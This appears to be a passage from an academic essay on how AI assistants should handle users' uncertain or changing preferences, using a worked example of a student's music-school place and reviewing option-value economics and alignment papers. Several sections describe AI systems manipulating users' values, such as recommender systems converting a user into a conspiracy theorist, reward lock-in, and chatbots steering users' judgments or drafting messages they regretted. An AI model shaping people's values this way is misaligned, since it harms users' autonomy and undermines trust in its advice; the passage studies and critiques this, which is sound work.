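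Mira's case has the same problem on a smaller scale, because an assistant that holds the place to keep her future open is letting some of her other plans lapse. Mills's criticism shows that an assistant can't be neutral by preserving as many options as possible. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that an assistant shouldn't make a large and final choice for someone who could make it herself. But to follow that rule, the assistant still has to judge which choices are large, and it can't do that by counting options.

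### Big decisions made with an AI

Ji's preprint applies the literature on big decisions to AI systems. Ji argues that in much of the work on AI ethics, researchers assume that a person already has a goal or life plan and ask whether the system helps her pursue it. Many large decisions come earlier, while she is still working out what to aim for. A system can then weaken her ability to make a meaningful choice while leaving her with the appearance of one, which Ji calls the illusion of opting.

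The paper opens with a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poetry between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to meet an agent who didn't exist. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office. A less extreme example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs she hopes to get.

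Ji worries mainly that a system may present a still-forming future as an ordinary uncertain quantity. A model can estimate whether an applicant will be admitted or employed, but it can't determine what it will mean to her to have become the person who lives that life. If Mira's assistant told her that music was a 25% match, she might take this for a measurement of something already in her, when it was a forecast of how the winter would change her. Under the first of Ji's three requirements, existential honesty, the assistant would have to tell her whether the figure was a measurement or a forecast and what its recommendation assumed. Under the second, ecological rationality, designers must account for people's circumstances, because a recommendation that one user weighs against other advice may be the only guidance another has.

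The third, counterfactual reparation, concerns the alternatives that a recommendation has closed. Ji wants systems to keep those alternatives visible before anyone makes an irreversible commitment, and institutions to offer second chances when a path fails. A second chance makes the first step less final, so it can partly replace waiting. Suppose the school would take Mira back in spring if she gave up the 4 she had gained by leaving. Giving up the place today would then be worth 5.5 by her later values and 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.625 by her present ones, so even then she would want the chance to return only if she gave her later values some weight.

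Ji's argument is conceptual. Ji doesn't test whether people who consult AI systems become worse at forming goals, and gives no rule for deciding when keeping an alternative open is worth the drawbacks. Ji argues for protecting options in order to protect a person's ability to form, question and revise her own aims, which Ji thinks is especially fragile for people with few advisers and little room for error. This could give an assistant a reason to leave Mira's decision open even if neither it nor Mira expected to learn anything by spring.

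## Whether waiting teaches the user anything

Holding the place is worth 4.75 to Mira if she knows by spring whether music suits her. But she won't learn this just by holding the place. She could spend the winter playing alone in the evenings, as she has for years, and still not know when she has to give the school an answer. Holding the place is then worth only 3, so she should give it up now, which is worth 4.

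The three views differ here. An assistant that is only waiting to hear from Mira doesn't need her to have any new experience. If it is waiting for her to learn something about herself, she usually has to do something first. But if doing it would create the preference she then reports, a defender of the third view will deny that she has learned anything about herself.

### When learning requires a step

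In Arrow and Fisher's model, news about the land arrives whether or not anyone builds on it. Fisher and Hanemann describe this as a "very important assumption" of their own version. Freeman dropped it in the second half of the 1984 article that Fisher and Hanemann later criticized, and Jon Miller and Frank Lad independently dropped it the same year. All three asked what happens if the planner can learn the consequences of development only by developing some of the land.

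Suppose that developing a whole tract of land yields a benefit of 1 in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to yield a further 4 or to do damage of 12. Benefits and damage are proportional to the share of the land developed. If the planner will learn which outcome to expect without developing any land, she should wait and develop only after good news, for an expected benefit of 2. If she will never learn, she should never develop, which is worth 0. The quasi-option value of leaving the land undeveloped for now is therefore 2.

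Now suppose she learns only if she first develops a share c of the tract. Waiting is worth 0 again, because it no longer brings any news, and its quasi-option value is gone. The trial is worth

c + 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 12c = 2 − 5c

The planner gets a payoff of c at once from developing a share c of the tract as a trial. After good news she develops the rest, and after bad news she stops but can't undo the damage to that share. Freeman assumed that any development, however little, reveals everything. In that case c can be tiny, and the planner does almost as well as someone who learns without developing any land. But if the trial has to cover more than 40% of the tract, she should develop none of it.

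Fisher and Hanemann thought that the practical importance of such dependent learning depended on two empirical questions, whether development is the only way to get the information and how much development is needed. They called the relation between the amount of development and the amount learned an "information production function". In Freeman's extreme version, the planner learns everything from developing the first acre and nothing from the rest. If the planner also learns something from later acres, the best trial may be larger than the smallest informative one. According to *Information and the concept of option value*, some of Hanemann's conclusions also need modifying when a planner can develop any share of the land instead of all or none.

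The usual case for preservation still holds when the planner is unsure what the land is worth undeveloped, because people can usually study the land without building on it. Fisher and Hanemann thought most decisions to which economists had applied quasi-option value were like this. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accepts that Miller and Lad's point undermines the standard results where it applies. But he expects that people will often learn more by conserving more, which strengthens the case for conservation.

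Learning that doesn't depend on development still takes work. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, people found a wild relative of corn by deliberately searching a remote mountain region. Preserving the mountains made the discovery possible, but someone still had to search them. Similarly, an assistant that only holds Mira's place keeps her option open without helping her learn anything.

### A trial for Mira

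Suppose Mira could take a winter course in which she would rehearse with other people for six hours a day and learn whether music suits her. Let k be the total value of the money, time and opportunities she would lose by taking it. Holding the place and taking the course is then worth 4.75 − k, which is better than giving up the place now if k is below 0.75.

Few courses would settle the matter. Suppose the course gives the right answer with probability a, whether or not music suits her. If she follows its verdict, holding the place is worth

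4a + 0.75 − k

Even a free course is then worth waiting for only if its result is right more than about 81% of the time. A longer course will probably be more accurate and more expensive, so the assistant also has to consider how accuracy changes with cost, which is its information production function. The invented figures below show how a medium-length course can be the best choice.

| What Mira does while the assistant holds the place | Chance of a correct verdict | Cost | Value of holding |
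|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | none | 0 | 3 |
| One weekend of rehearsals | 0.85 | 0.1 | 4.05 |
| One week | 0.95 | 0.25 | 4.3 |
| The whole winter | 1 | 0.6 | 4.15 |

Giving up the place now is still worth 4, so each of these trials beats it, though the weekend only barely does.

Perhaps no course resembles the school closely enough, and Mira could find out only by enrolling. If enrolling is final, she should give up the place now. But suppose the school lets students withdraw after a term, and withdrawing would leave her with an outcome worth L. Enrolling is then worth 2.5 + 0.75L, which is more than 4 if L is above 2. If L were 2.8, enrolling would be worth 4.6, more than any trial in the table. As in Freeman's case, the prospect of learning favors taking the step. The assistant should read the school's rules on withdrawal and refunds before it decides that holding the place is cautious.

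A person can learn about one option by trying a related one. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (2017) describes someone whose beliefs about her tastes for different goods are connected, so she learns something about others by consuming one. Mira may likewise learn a little about whether she would like a conservatory from an evening with amateurs. The paper also shows how a person's choices can reveal that she is experimenting. Suppose she prefers option b to option u today if she will have neither tomorrow, but prefers u to b if she can choose between the two again tomorrow. She doesn't expect to enjoy u more today, so she must want to learn from trying it.

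The assistant can similarly ask Mira whether she would take the winter course even if she had already given up her place. If she would, she expects to enjoy it for its own sake. The assistant should subtract that enjoyment when it calculates k, which may be close to zero or even negative. If she wants the course only while the place is open, she wants it for the information, and the assistant should subtract nothing.

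### What people never get around to trying

Someone left to herself may not try the things she needs to try to learn what she likes. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) starts from the fact that trying something new means giving up something familiar. It concludes that people are less likely to learn their tastes if they are impatient, averse to risk, poor or short of time. They are also less likely to learn whether they like goods that are rare or expensive, that must be bought in large quantities, or that they initially judge unfavorably. A place at a music school has nearly all of these features. Mira can't buy just a week of it, and she estimates that taking it up is worth 2.5 and the alternative 4.

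In their theory, a person's choices eventually settle down, but they may settle on the wrong things. The losses from her mistakes shrink over time but don't necessarily disappear. She should also become more unfairly pessimistic about untried things, because she tends to try what she overrates and correct herself, but leaves alone what she underrates, so that error stays. A settled habit is therefore weak evidence that Mira has compared the alternatives, and if the assistant asks her which trials she would like, she will tend to leave out whatever she underrates. The assistive bandit had a similar remedy, in which the robot occasionally pulled an arm that the human hadn't asked for.

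The same three economists tested some of these ideas in an online experiment, described in *Preference Discovery* (2019). Participants chose among fictitious goods over a limited number of rounds. The experimenters assigned each good a value but gave participants only initial guesses of it. According to the version published in 2025, participants eventually learned most, but not all, of their assigned preferences. They reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds and tried fewer new goods as time went on. One would expect even a perfectly rational player to slow down somewhat, because a discovery in the last few rounds leaves little time to use it.

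The early reversals matter for an assistant. If Mira hates her first rehearsal but loves her third, an assistant that released her place after the first would have mistaken her least reliable reaction for her settled preference. The experiment is limited, though, because the experimenters gave participants the preferences they were to discover. It shows how well people search for preferences they already have, but not whether Mira had one before she tried.

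### How a trial can fail to inform

Mira may also have plenty of experience and learn little from it. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a consumer with fixed tastes who doesn't know what they are. Each experience is a bundle of goods or features, and she observes only how much she enjoyed the whole:

u = α + Σᵢ xᵢβᵢ + ε

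Here xᵢ is the amount of feature i in the bundle, βᵢ is what a unit of that feature is really worth to her, α is a baseline she knows, and ε is random noise with variance σ². She estimates the β's from all her past experiences by least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. If X is the table of those experiences, with one row for each, the uncertainty of her estimates is

Var(β̂) = σ²(X′X)⁻¹

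The matrix X′X records how much of each feature the user has experienced and how often features occurred together. If two features always occurred together, she can't tell which one she enjoyed.

Suppose Mira goes to ten rehearsals, and her best friend plays beside her at nine of them. Only the rehearsal without the friend lets her judge what rehearsing is worth apart from the company, so her estimate has variance σ², the variance of a single evening's observation. If the friend had come to five of the ten, the variance would have been σ²/5, and the same number of rehearsals would have been five times as informative about the music.

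A trial can even leave her beliefs unchanged. Suppose she underrates rehearsing by 2 and overrates life in the school's city by 2. A course that gives her one unit of each will, on average, be as pleasant as she expected, so she will see no reason to revise either estimate, although both are wrong. Della Lena and colleagues show that, in their model, people learn the most by trying one good at a time. When nobody knows which estimates are wrong, a person learns fastest by breaking up the combinations that already dominate her history and slowest by repeating them.

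The theorems assume a consumer with unchanging linear tastes, and the authors didn't test them on people. Still, they suggest how an assistant should arrange a trial. It might book some rehearsals without the friend, or a week of playing in Mira's own town. If it chose whatever resembled her past bookings, she might enjoy the winter but learn almost nothing relevant to the school.

### Discovered or constructed preferences

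All of this assumes that Mira's taste for music already exists and can be discovered. The economist Charles Plott defended a general version of that idea in 1996. As *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) summarizes his account, people learn what they need through reflection and practice, and their choices become consistent along the way. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic have argued instead that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, drawing on whatever the situation offers. If Plott is right about Mira, the winter course measures a taste she already has, but if Slovic is right, it may give her a firm opinion that a different course would have reversed.

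The best-known evidence for construction comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether she would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number, then stated the most she would pay. Students with numbers in the top half offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the top fifth offered $56 on average and the bottom fifth $16. Yet the students ranked related goods sensibly, and almost all offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball.

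Those students may have had too little experience of the goods, but in a second experiment students heard what they were pricing. The researchers played an unpleasant noise to 132 students, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The students then named the payments they would require for longer and shorter bursts, and sat through the noise when they won the right to. Those who had first considered 50 cents kept asking for more, about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents in the other group. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. Hearing the noise repeatedly didn't bring the groups' prices together, although that kind of practice should reveal a preference if there is one.

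Later experiments give less reason to worry. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) looked for the same influence on prices for ordinary goods and lotteries and found very little. When Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment, the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant. Random numbers can probably move people's valuations, but the original effects are a poor guide to how much they will do so elsewhere.

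Unstable answers don't prove that people construct their preferences either. The consumer in Della Lena and colleagues' model has fixed tastes, but her estimates of them shift with the bundles she has met. A good evening raises her estimate of whatever came with it, and sometimes of things linked to it only through other evenings. To an observer, she may look as if she makes up her preferences to suit the occasion. That explanation works for Mira's changing opinion of rehearsals but less well for the keyboard, because a student can't learn from a social security number how much she will like typing.

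Practice doesn't remove all variation either. Supermarket scanner data in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* indicate that shoppers' preferences for meat and vegetables in spring differ notably from those in other seasons, especially fall and winter, even though these people had bought food hundreds of times. They may know what they like in each season, in which case there is a stable pattern to discover, but one winter's purchases wouldn't reveal it. For the same reason, a winter course is limited evidence about life year-round.

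For Mira's assistant, the anchoring experiments matter mainly for interpreting the result of a trial. Participants ranked their options sensibly even when the amounts they named were arbitrary. If the assistant asks Mira after the course how much music is worth to her, the number she gives may depend on how it phrased the question. It would do better to describe the two lives she can actually have and ask which she prefers. Before the course, it can't avoid such numbers, because it can't decide from a ranking alone whether to hold the place.

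The assistant should also discount a trial that may change Mira's preferences instead of informing her about them. Paul expects transformative experiences to do this, and a winter of six-hour rehearsals might be one. Suppose the course would leave Mira devoted to music with probability 0.25, whatever she was like beforehand. Holding the place would still be worth 4.75 − k by her later values. But her present values put a musical life at only 2.5, so holding the place would be worth 2.875 − k by those values, and she wouldn't take the course even if k were zero. The assistant should therefore prefer trials that are short compared with the life being tested. A weekend of rehearsals is a less accurate test than a winter of them, but it is also less likely to create the preference it was meant to test.

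### Expecting to stay the same

Mira has to judge beforehand whether a trial might change her mind, and people may be bad at this. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports six studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the first, 7,519 adults described their personalities. Some then described themselves as they had been ten years earlier, and others as they expected to be in ten years. At every age, people expected less change over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered over the past ten. Studies of values and of tastes such as favorite food and music had similar results.

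In another of the studies, some of the 170 participants said what they would pay today to see the band that had been their favorite ten years before, and the average was $80. The others said what they would pay now to see their current favorite band in ten years. Their average was $129, or 61% more, which suggests that they expected their taste to last better than the first group's had.

The main doubt about the comparison is that the people who predicted and the people who remembered were different people, and memory may exaggerate change. Quoidbach and colleagues checked their personality results against a national survey that had measured the same Americans twice, about ten years apart, and found that actual change was close to what people remembered. But a small predicted change needn't be an illusion. Someone who is equally likely to become one point more or one point less outgoing should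 predict no change on average, even though she is certain to change by a point. If researchers compare the size of predicted and actual changes, she will seem to have underestimated how much she would change, when she was only unsure of the direction. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, but the sample was small and the tickets were hypothetical.

If the illusion is real, it can mislead Mira in two ways. She may underestimate the probability that she will come to love music. Judged by her later values, holding the place is worthwhile if that probability is above one in seven, so if she says one in ten when the truth is one in four, she will tell the assistant to give up a place she would have wanted. She may also pay too much to protect an option that suits her present taste, as the concertgoers seem to have done. If she adored music today, she might insist on holding the place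 at any price because she couldn't imagine adoring anything else.

Her forecast is therefore an unreliable basis for deciding whether to hold or release the place. The studies measure averages over thousands of people, so the assistant can't use them to work out how far to correct one person's forecast. If the loss from a weekend of rehearsals is only 0.1, the assistant can suggest that she go before it writes to the school. If there is no such trial, it can at least tell her that other people have tended to expect less change than they later remembered, and let her revise her estimate of one in ten herself.

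## Whether the assistant shapes the values it waits for

An assistant that suggests rehearsals, chooses the teacher and asks Mira afterward how it went can affect what she wants by spring. Her choice is then partly evidence about the assistant. Suppose it encourages her so warmly all winter that, even if music doesn't suit her, there is a one in three chance that she will ask for the place. When she does ask for it, she will be wrong half the time. Holding the place is then worth

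0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 0) = 4

which is no better than giving it up today. The off-switch game and the delayed specification game can't represent this problem, because nothing the assistant does in them changes what the user wants.

### Rewards that change with the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model in which it can. The standard model of an agent acting over time, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, rules for moving between states and a single reward function. Their dynamic-reward version has a family of reward functions, R_θ, and θ indicates which of them the person has at the moment. They call θ her cognitive state, and it covers anything that affects her judgments, including beliefs and moods. Each action can change both the world and the person, with probabilities

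T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

where s is the state of the world, a is the action and t counts the steps. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every reward function and how its actions would change them. Any difficulty that remains is therefore not due to ignorance of what the person wants.

The main difficulty is that "best" may have no clear meaning. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it gets the most reward when R_θ scores every step. The model is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach.

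In their central example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by Bob's natural values | −100 | 10 |
| Judged by his values as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Bob's natural values imply that the system should never show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the other values imply that it always should.

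One could judge each moment by the values Bob holds at that moment, since he is the one living through it. The first exposure then counts as −100 and every later one as +100. Over H steps, converting him scores −100 + 100(H − 1), and leaving him alone scores 10H. Conversion scores higher from three steps on, and over ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. If his initial objection were stronger, and the first exposure counted as −1,000, the system would still convert him given 13 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a system with a long enough horizon will bring about a permanent change in a person if their average reward per step would be higher after the change than it could ever be before. They argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's values when she clicks.

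Using Bob's initial values throughout seems safer, because the system then gains nothing by giving him values that are easier to satisfy. If he starts in his natural state, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward function, the system keeps him one, and if he stopped being one, it would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his reward function periodically may not help, because as long as he is a conspiracy theorist he will ask for more of the same.

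An assistant that goes by a person's initial values can even have reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Going by his initial values, his assistant should push him into that life and keep him there, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

### Learning her values or choosing them

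Suppose that Mira's values are unformed, and that the assistant could make sure she came to love music, through the concerts it booked and the people it introduced. Let v be the values she might have in spring and v(a) the worth of choice a by those values. If her values form without interference, holding the place is worth an average of maxima by her later values. If the assistant picks her values, the average becomes another maximum:

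Eᵥ[ maxₐ v(a) ] = 4.75

maxᵥ maxₐ v(a) = 10

The extra 5.25 is a reward for influence, not value of information, because the assistant has learned nothing. It counts as a gain only by the values that the influence produced. By Mira's present values, a winter of cultivation followed by a musical life is worth 2.5, less than the 2.875 she gets from holding the place undisturbed and much less than the 4 from giving it up.

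Influence can also remove the reason to wait. Suppose there is a fact about whether music suits Mira, and the assistant talks her out of music today. She now feels certain, so she expects to learn nothing by spring and puts the quasi-option value at zero. She gives up the place for 4 and loses the 0.75 she could have expected to gain by holding it. If the assistant had known the truth and told her, she would also have felt certain and seen no reason to wait, but she would have averaged 5.5.

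So ending Mira's uncertainty isn't a benefit in itself. An assistant that aims to reduce her doubts, or just to get the school's letter answered, may find it easier to make her feel sure than to help her find out what she values.

### Eight objectives and one place at a school

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring what a system does when the person's values can change. Once a designer has picked one, recording the whole history in the state turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. This restores the usual formulas but doesn't determine which way of scoring to use. The same is true of the deeper utility that might make quasi-option value work for unformed values.

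The last column of the table applies each objective to Mira's unformed values, assuming that the assistant could make her love music and that giving up the place wouldn't change how her values form. These are calculations from her example, not results from the paper.

| Objective | Whose values judge | Main weakness | Mira's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, those she has then | Rewards influence that pays off later | Hold it and make her love music (10) |
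| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Ignores everything she wanted before | Hold it and make her love music (10) |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Locks them in, and may make her miserable | Give it up now (4 against 2.875) |
| Natural shifts reward | A mixture of those she might have had without the system | Can still reward unwanted influence | Give it up now (4 against 2.875) |
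| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction | Hold it and leave her alone (4.75) |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, for the current step only | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable | Ignore whatever it would bring in spring |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the set | Decide at once by that set |
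| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often permits only inaction | Do whatever would happen by default |

ParetoUD allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reachable reward function, a property called unambiguous desirability (UD). Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved under one of these reward functions without getting worse under another.

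The natural shifts row includes the one in four chance that Mira will come to love music, but its formula scores each outcome by the average of the values she might have had, whichever she actually has. It therefore leaves out the whole advantage of waiting, which is that she can take up the place only if she loves music.

If silence keeps the place open until spring, and we set aside plans that involve tossing a coin, an assistant following ParetoUD holds the place. Giving it up would be worse for a Mira who loved music, and taking it up would be worse for the other possible Miras. But if the school treats silence as a refusal, the assistant lets the place go, because holding it is worse than the default by Mira's present values. ParetoUD protects the default set by the school's rules, whether or not that default keeps the option open.

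Only constrained real-time reward gives the assistant the familiar reason to wait, with a value of 4.75. It does so because the assistant may not change how her values develop under this constraint, and a winter course of rehearsals might change them a great deal. The assistant could therefore keep her place open but couldn't suggest the rehearsals that might make waiting useful.

Pettigrew recommends a weighted average of past and future selves, which is not one of the eight. Using this average also gives the assistant a reason to influence Mira, because her later self needs much less weight to justify holding the place if the assistant can guarantee the change.

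Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their evidence is a few toy examples with rewards they chose, and they admit that readers may disagree about which behavior is desirable. These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

Designers can't solve the problem by adjusting how far ahead a system plans. A system that plans only two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, since converting him brings no net benefit that soon. But a system that plans one step ahead serves clickbait, because it counts the click and not the reader's later disillusionment. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid this.

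### A record that holds her back

Lock-in doesn't require a reward function that developers learn once and never update. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model personal assistants that keep updating their picture of their users. Let V be a user's values, M the assistant's record of them and E the values that would suit her surroundings best. Without the model's terms for random exploration and the influence of friends, the rules for each step are

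M becomes (1 − λ)M + λV

V becomes V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant's record of a user's values moves toward her current values at a rate λ. Her values move toward what her surroundings teach her at a rate w, and toward the assistant's record at a rate α. Tomašev and colleagues call α alignment strength, because an assistant that sticks closely to its record tends to reinforce the values in it.

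Some invented numbers show the effect. Mira's values and the record both start at 0, and a winter among musicians pulls her toward 1 with w = 0.2 a week. Without an assistant she reaches 0.93 after twelve weeks. With α = 0.3 and a slow record, λ = 0.1, she reaches only 0.55. A faster record, with λ = 0.5, gets her to 0.79. If E keeps moving by an amount d each week, the same rules imply that she eventually trails it by

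(d/w)(1 + α/λ)

With the slow record she is four times as far behind as she would be without an assistant.

The user may not notice, because in this model her chance of using the assistant depends only on how closely its record matches her values. If the record and her values both fall behind new conditions, she keeps trusting the assistant, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. They conclude that keeping alignment strength fixed can make it harder for people to adapt, and that a more adaptive form of alignment may be better.

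An assistant like this could hold Mira's place until spring and still deprive her of most of the benefit of waiting. The closer her spring values are to her present ones, the less likely she is to choose differently, and the less she gains by choosing later. But the model uses only equations and simulations, with no data on people. It also assumes that some set of values, E, would suit her best, and that she can approach or miss it. This assumption is a better fit for someone who is discovering what suits her than for someone for whom no best values exist yet.

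### Guarantees for preferences that ignore the assistant

Some theoretical results do cover changing preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* compares what a human and an assistant earn over T rounds with what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned on the same sequence of preferences. One rule tells the human how to act on each preference, and the other tells the assistant how to respond to each action. The regret is

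α · max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σₜ rₜ

where α is now a fraction between 0 and 1, πᴴ and πᴬ are the two rules, and rₜ is what the pair actually earned in round t. For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the paper gives efficient algorithms whose regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore tends to zero, and in the long run the pair earns at least about 63% of the benchmark. Halving the shortfall takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the two start with a shared code that translates sequences of human actions into rules for the assistant, regret grows only as √T, and four times as many rounds are enough. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 63% unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

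These guarantees require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If preferences respond to play, a different pair of rules would have faced different preferences, so comparing two pairs on the same sequence no longer measures what the better pair would have achieved. The paper proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance when an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. Mira isn't an adversary, and her tastes may respond to the assistant in mild and predictable ways, so this result doesn't rule out useful guarantees for her. However, the paper's existing guarantees don't cover her. Even a perfect guarantee about reward wouldn't be reassuring by itself, since the system that converted Bob also earned a great deal of reward.

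### What assistants do in conversation

Evidence about how far assistants shape people's values is still limited. The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of the study's four authors work. An automated tool rated each conversation without showing the researchers users' raw data.

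Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, her value judgments or her actions. Their example is a user deciding whether to support clearing a forest for a local development. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It might leave her with the right facts but press her to rank economic needs above the forest when that isn't what she values. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

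Sharma and colleagues argue that a conversation can distort a user's value judgments if she hands moral or normative judgments over to the assistant. Some assistants declared a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about the relationship, instead of helping the user clarify her own values. Their test is whether her judgments still reflect her values, and they don't count a change in behavior or deference to the assistant as disempowering in itself.

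Severe cases were rare. Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality was the most common kind and appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so severe potential to distort value judgments was even rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. The rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle, where Mira's question would belong. In a separate set of conversations that users submitted with feedback, moderate or severe potential appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

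These figures mostly measure potential rather than actual effects, because a transcript rarely shows what someone valued before or did afterward. Exceptions include users who sent messages the assistant had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The study also examined conversations one at a time, so it would miss an assistant that nudged Mira each week from October to March.

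Users gave a thumbs-up to the flagged conversations more often than to others. This matters because developers often train models on people's ratings of finished responses. Carroll and colleagues compare that practice to final reward, under which people judge a system by the values they hold after interacting with it. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. Mira's satisfaction with her assistant in spring would therefore be weak evidence that it had not changed her values.

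An assistant may favor one side without anyone intending it. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations between each of three older open language models and another model playing the user. The simulated user faced choices between self-direction and security, such as whether to leave a stable job for freer work, or between power and concern for everyone's welfare. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the assistant's internal activity to measure which value the assistant was expressing.

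Without instructions, all three models leaned toward self-direction and toward general welfare. When the researchers steered the assistant toward one value and the user toward the other, the side that matched the model's leaning won in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether that side was the assistant or the user.

In one unsteered conversation, an undecided user asked whether to leave a secure job. The assistant's first reply was balanced, with a score of 0.02. By the seventh turn, the user wondered whether boredom had made the alternative look romantic. The assistant replied that the user seemed "genuinely" unfulfilled, and its score rose to 1.38 in favor of self-direction. When the user came back to money in the last turn, the score fell to −0.22.

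If Mira had that conversation about the music school, she might take the seventh reply as an insight into herself when it mostly reflected how developers had trained the model. But this result comes from a single run, and Liscio and colleagues warn that simulated users can't show how real people would respond. They measured only what the assistant expressed, using a classifier they hadn't checked against human judgments of the conversations.

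Their attempts at correction were not very successful. Instructions to favor the other value often stopped working within a few turns. Directly altering the model's internal activity had a longer-lasting effect, but in some directions it made the replies repetitive nonsense. They didn't test an instruction to stay neutral, which is what Mira would need.

### Where advice becomes distortion

One could reply that all advice influences people. Mira's teachers, her friends and the school's brochure will also affect her tastes, yet she can still learn from them. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this. They expect most deployed systems to change people's preferences, intentionally or not, and note that beneficial influence may be the whole purpose of a tutor or therapy chatbot. The second and third views therefore need a way to distinguish influence that helps Mira find or form her values from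 influence that replaces them.

Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system influences someone if her reward functions develop differently from how they would have developed had it done nothing. This may detect influence, but it can't show whether the influence is legitimate, since a weekend of rehearsals and a weekend of flattery might both change Mira's path. Doing nothing isn't always a neutral baseline either, since an assistant that stays silent while a deadline passes makes a large difference to her winter.

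One can also ask whether the assistant's advice depends on the truth. If Mira puts the chance that music suits her at one in four, honest information will sometimes raise her estimate and sometimes lower it, and the average of her possible new estimates must still be one in four. An assistant that she can expect to leave her more enthusiastic, whatever the facts, fails this test. Passing it isn't sufficient, though. Suppose the assistant convinced her at random, one time in four, that music suited her, and otherwise that it didn't. Her estimates would average out correctly, but acting on them would be worth only

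0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.625

which is less than she gets by ignoring the assistant and giving up the place. Its encouragement must also be more likely when music does suit her.

That works well for self-uncertainty, where advice can follow values Mira already has, but it doesn't help when her values are unformed. Sharma and colleagues' standard of authenticity has the same limit. They treat values as something each person must discover for herself, but a judgment can't be faithful or unfaithful to values that don't exist yet.

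Her later approval is too easy to obtain to decide the matter, as Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories illustrates. Carroll and colleagues make the problem harder with a second example that has exactly the same numbers. Diana is slumped on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 while she is tired and at +100 once she is energized. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. If they are right, no general formula based only on the states, actions and rewards can give the correct answer in both cases.

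The numbers can't distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. One possible difference is that Diana hired the trainer to overrule her when she was tired, while Bob never asked anyone to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about being changed, but Mira can. She could tell the assistant in the autumn that it may book rehearsals and pass on what her teachers say, but may not try to persuade her either way. She has to do this early, because in spring the assistant would be asking someone it had already helped to shape. She also has to be fairly specific, since an assistant could take a general request to help her decide as permission for either kind of weekend.

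## Whether an assistant can tell which uncertainty it faces

If Mira knows what she wants, the assistant should ask her. If she has yet to find out, it should consider holding the place at the school and suggesting a trial. If her values are unformed, any reason to wait must be of a different kind. But in all three situations she may open the assistant's message about the school, start typing a reply and close it again, so the assistant can't tell from this behavior alone which situation it faces.

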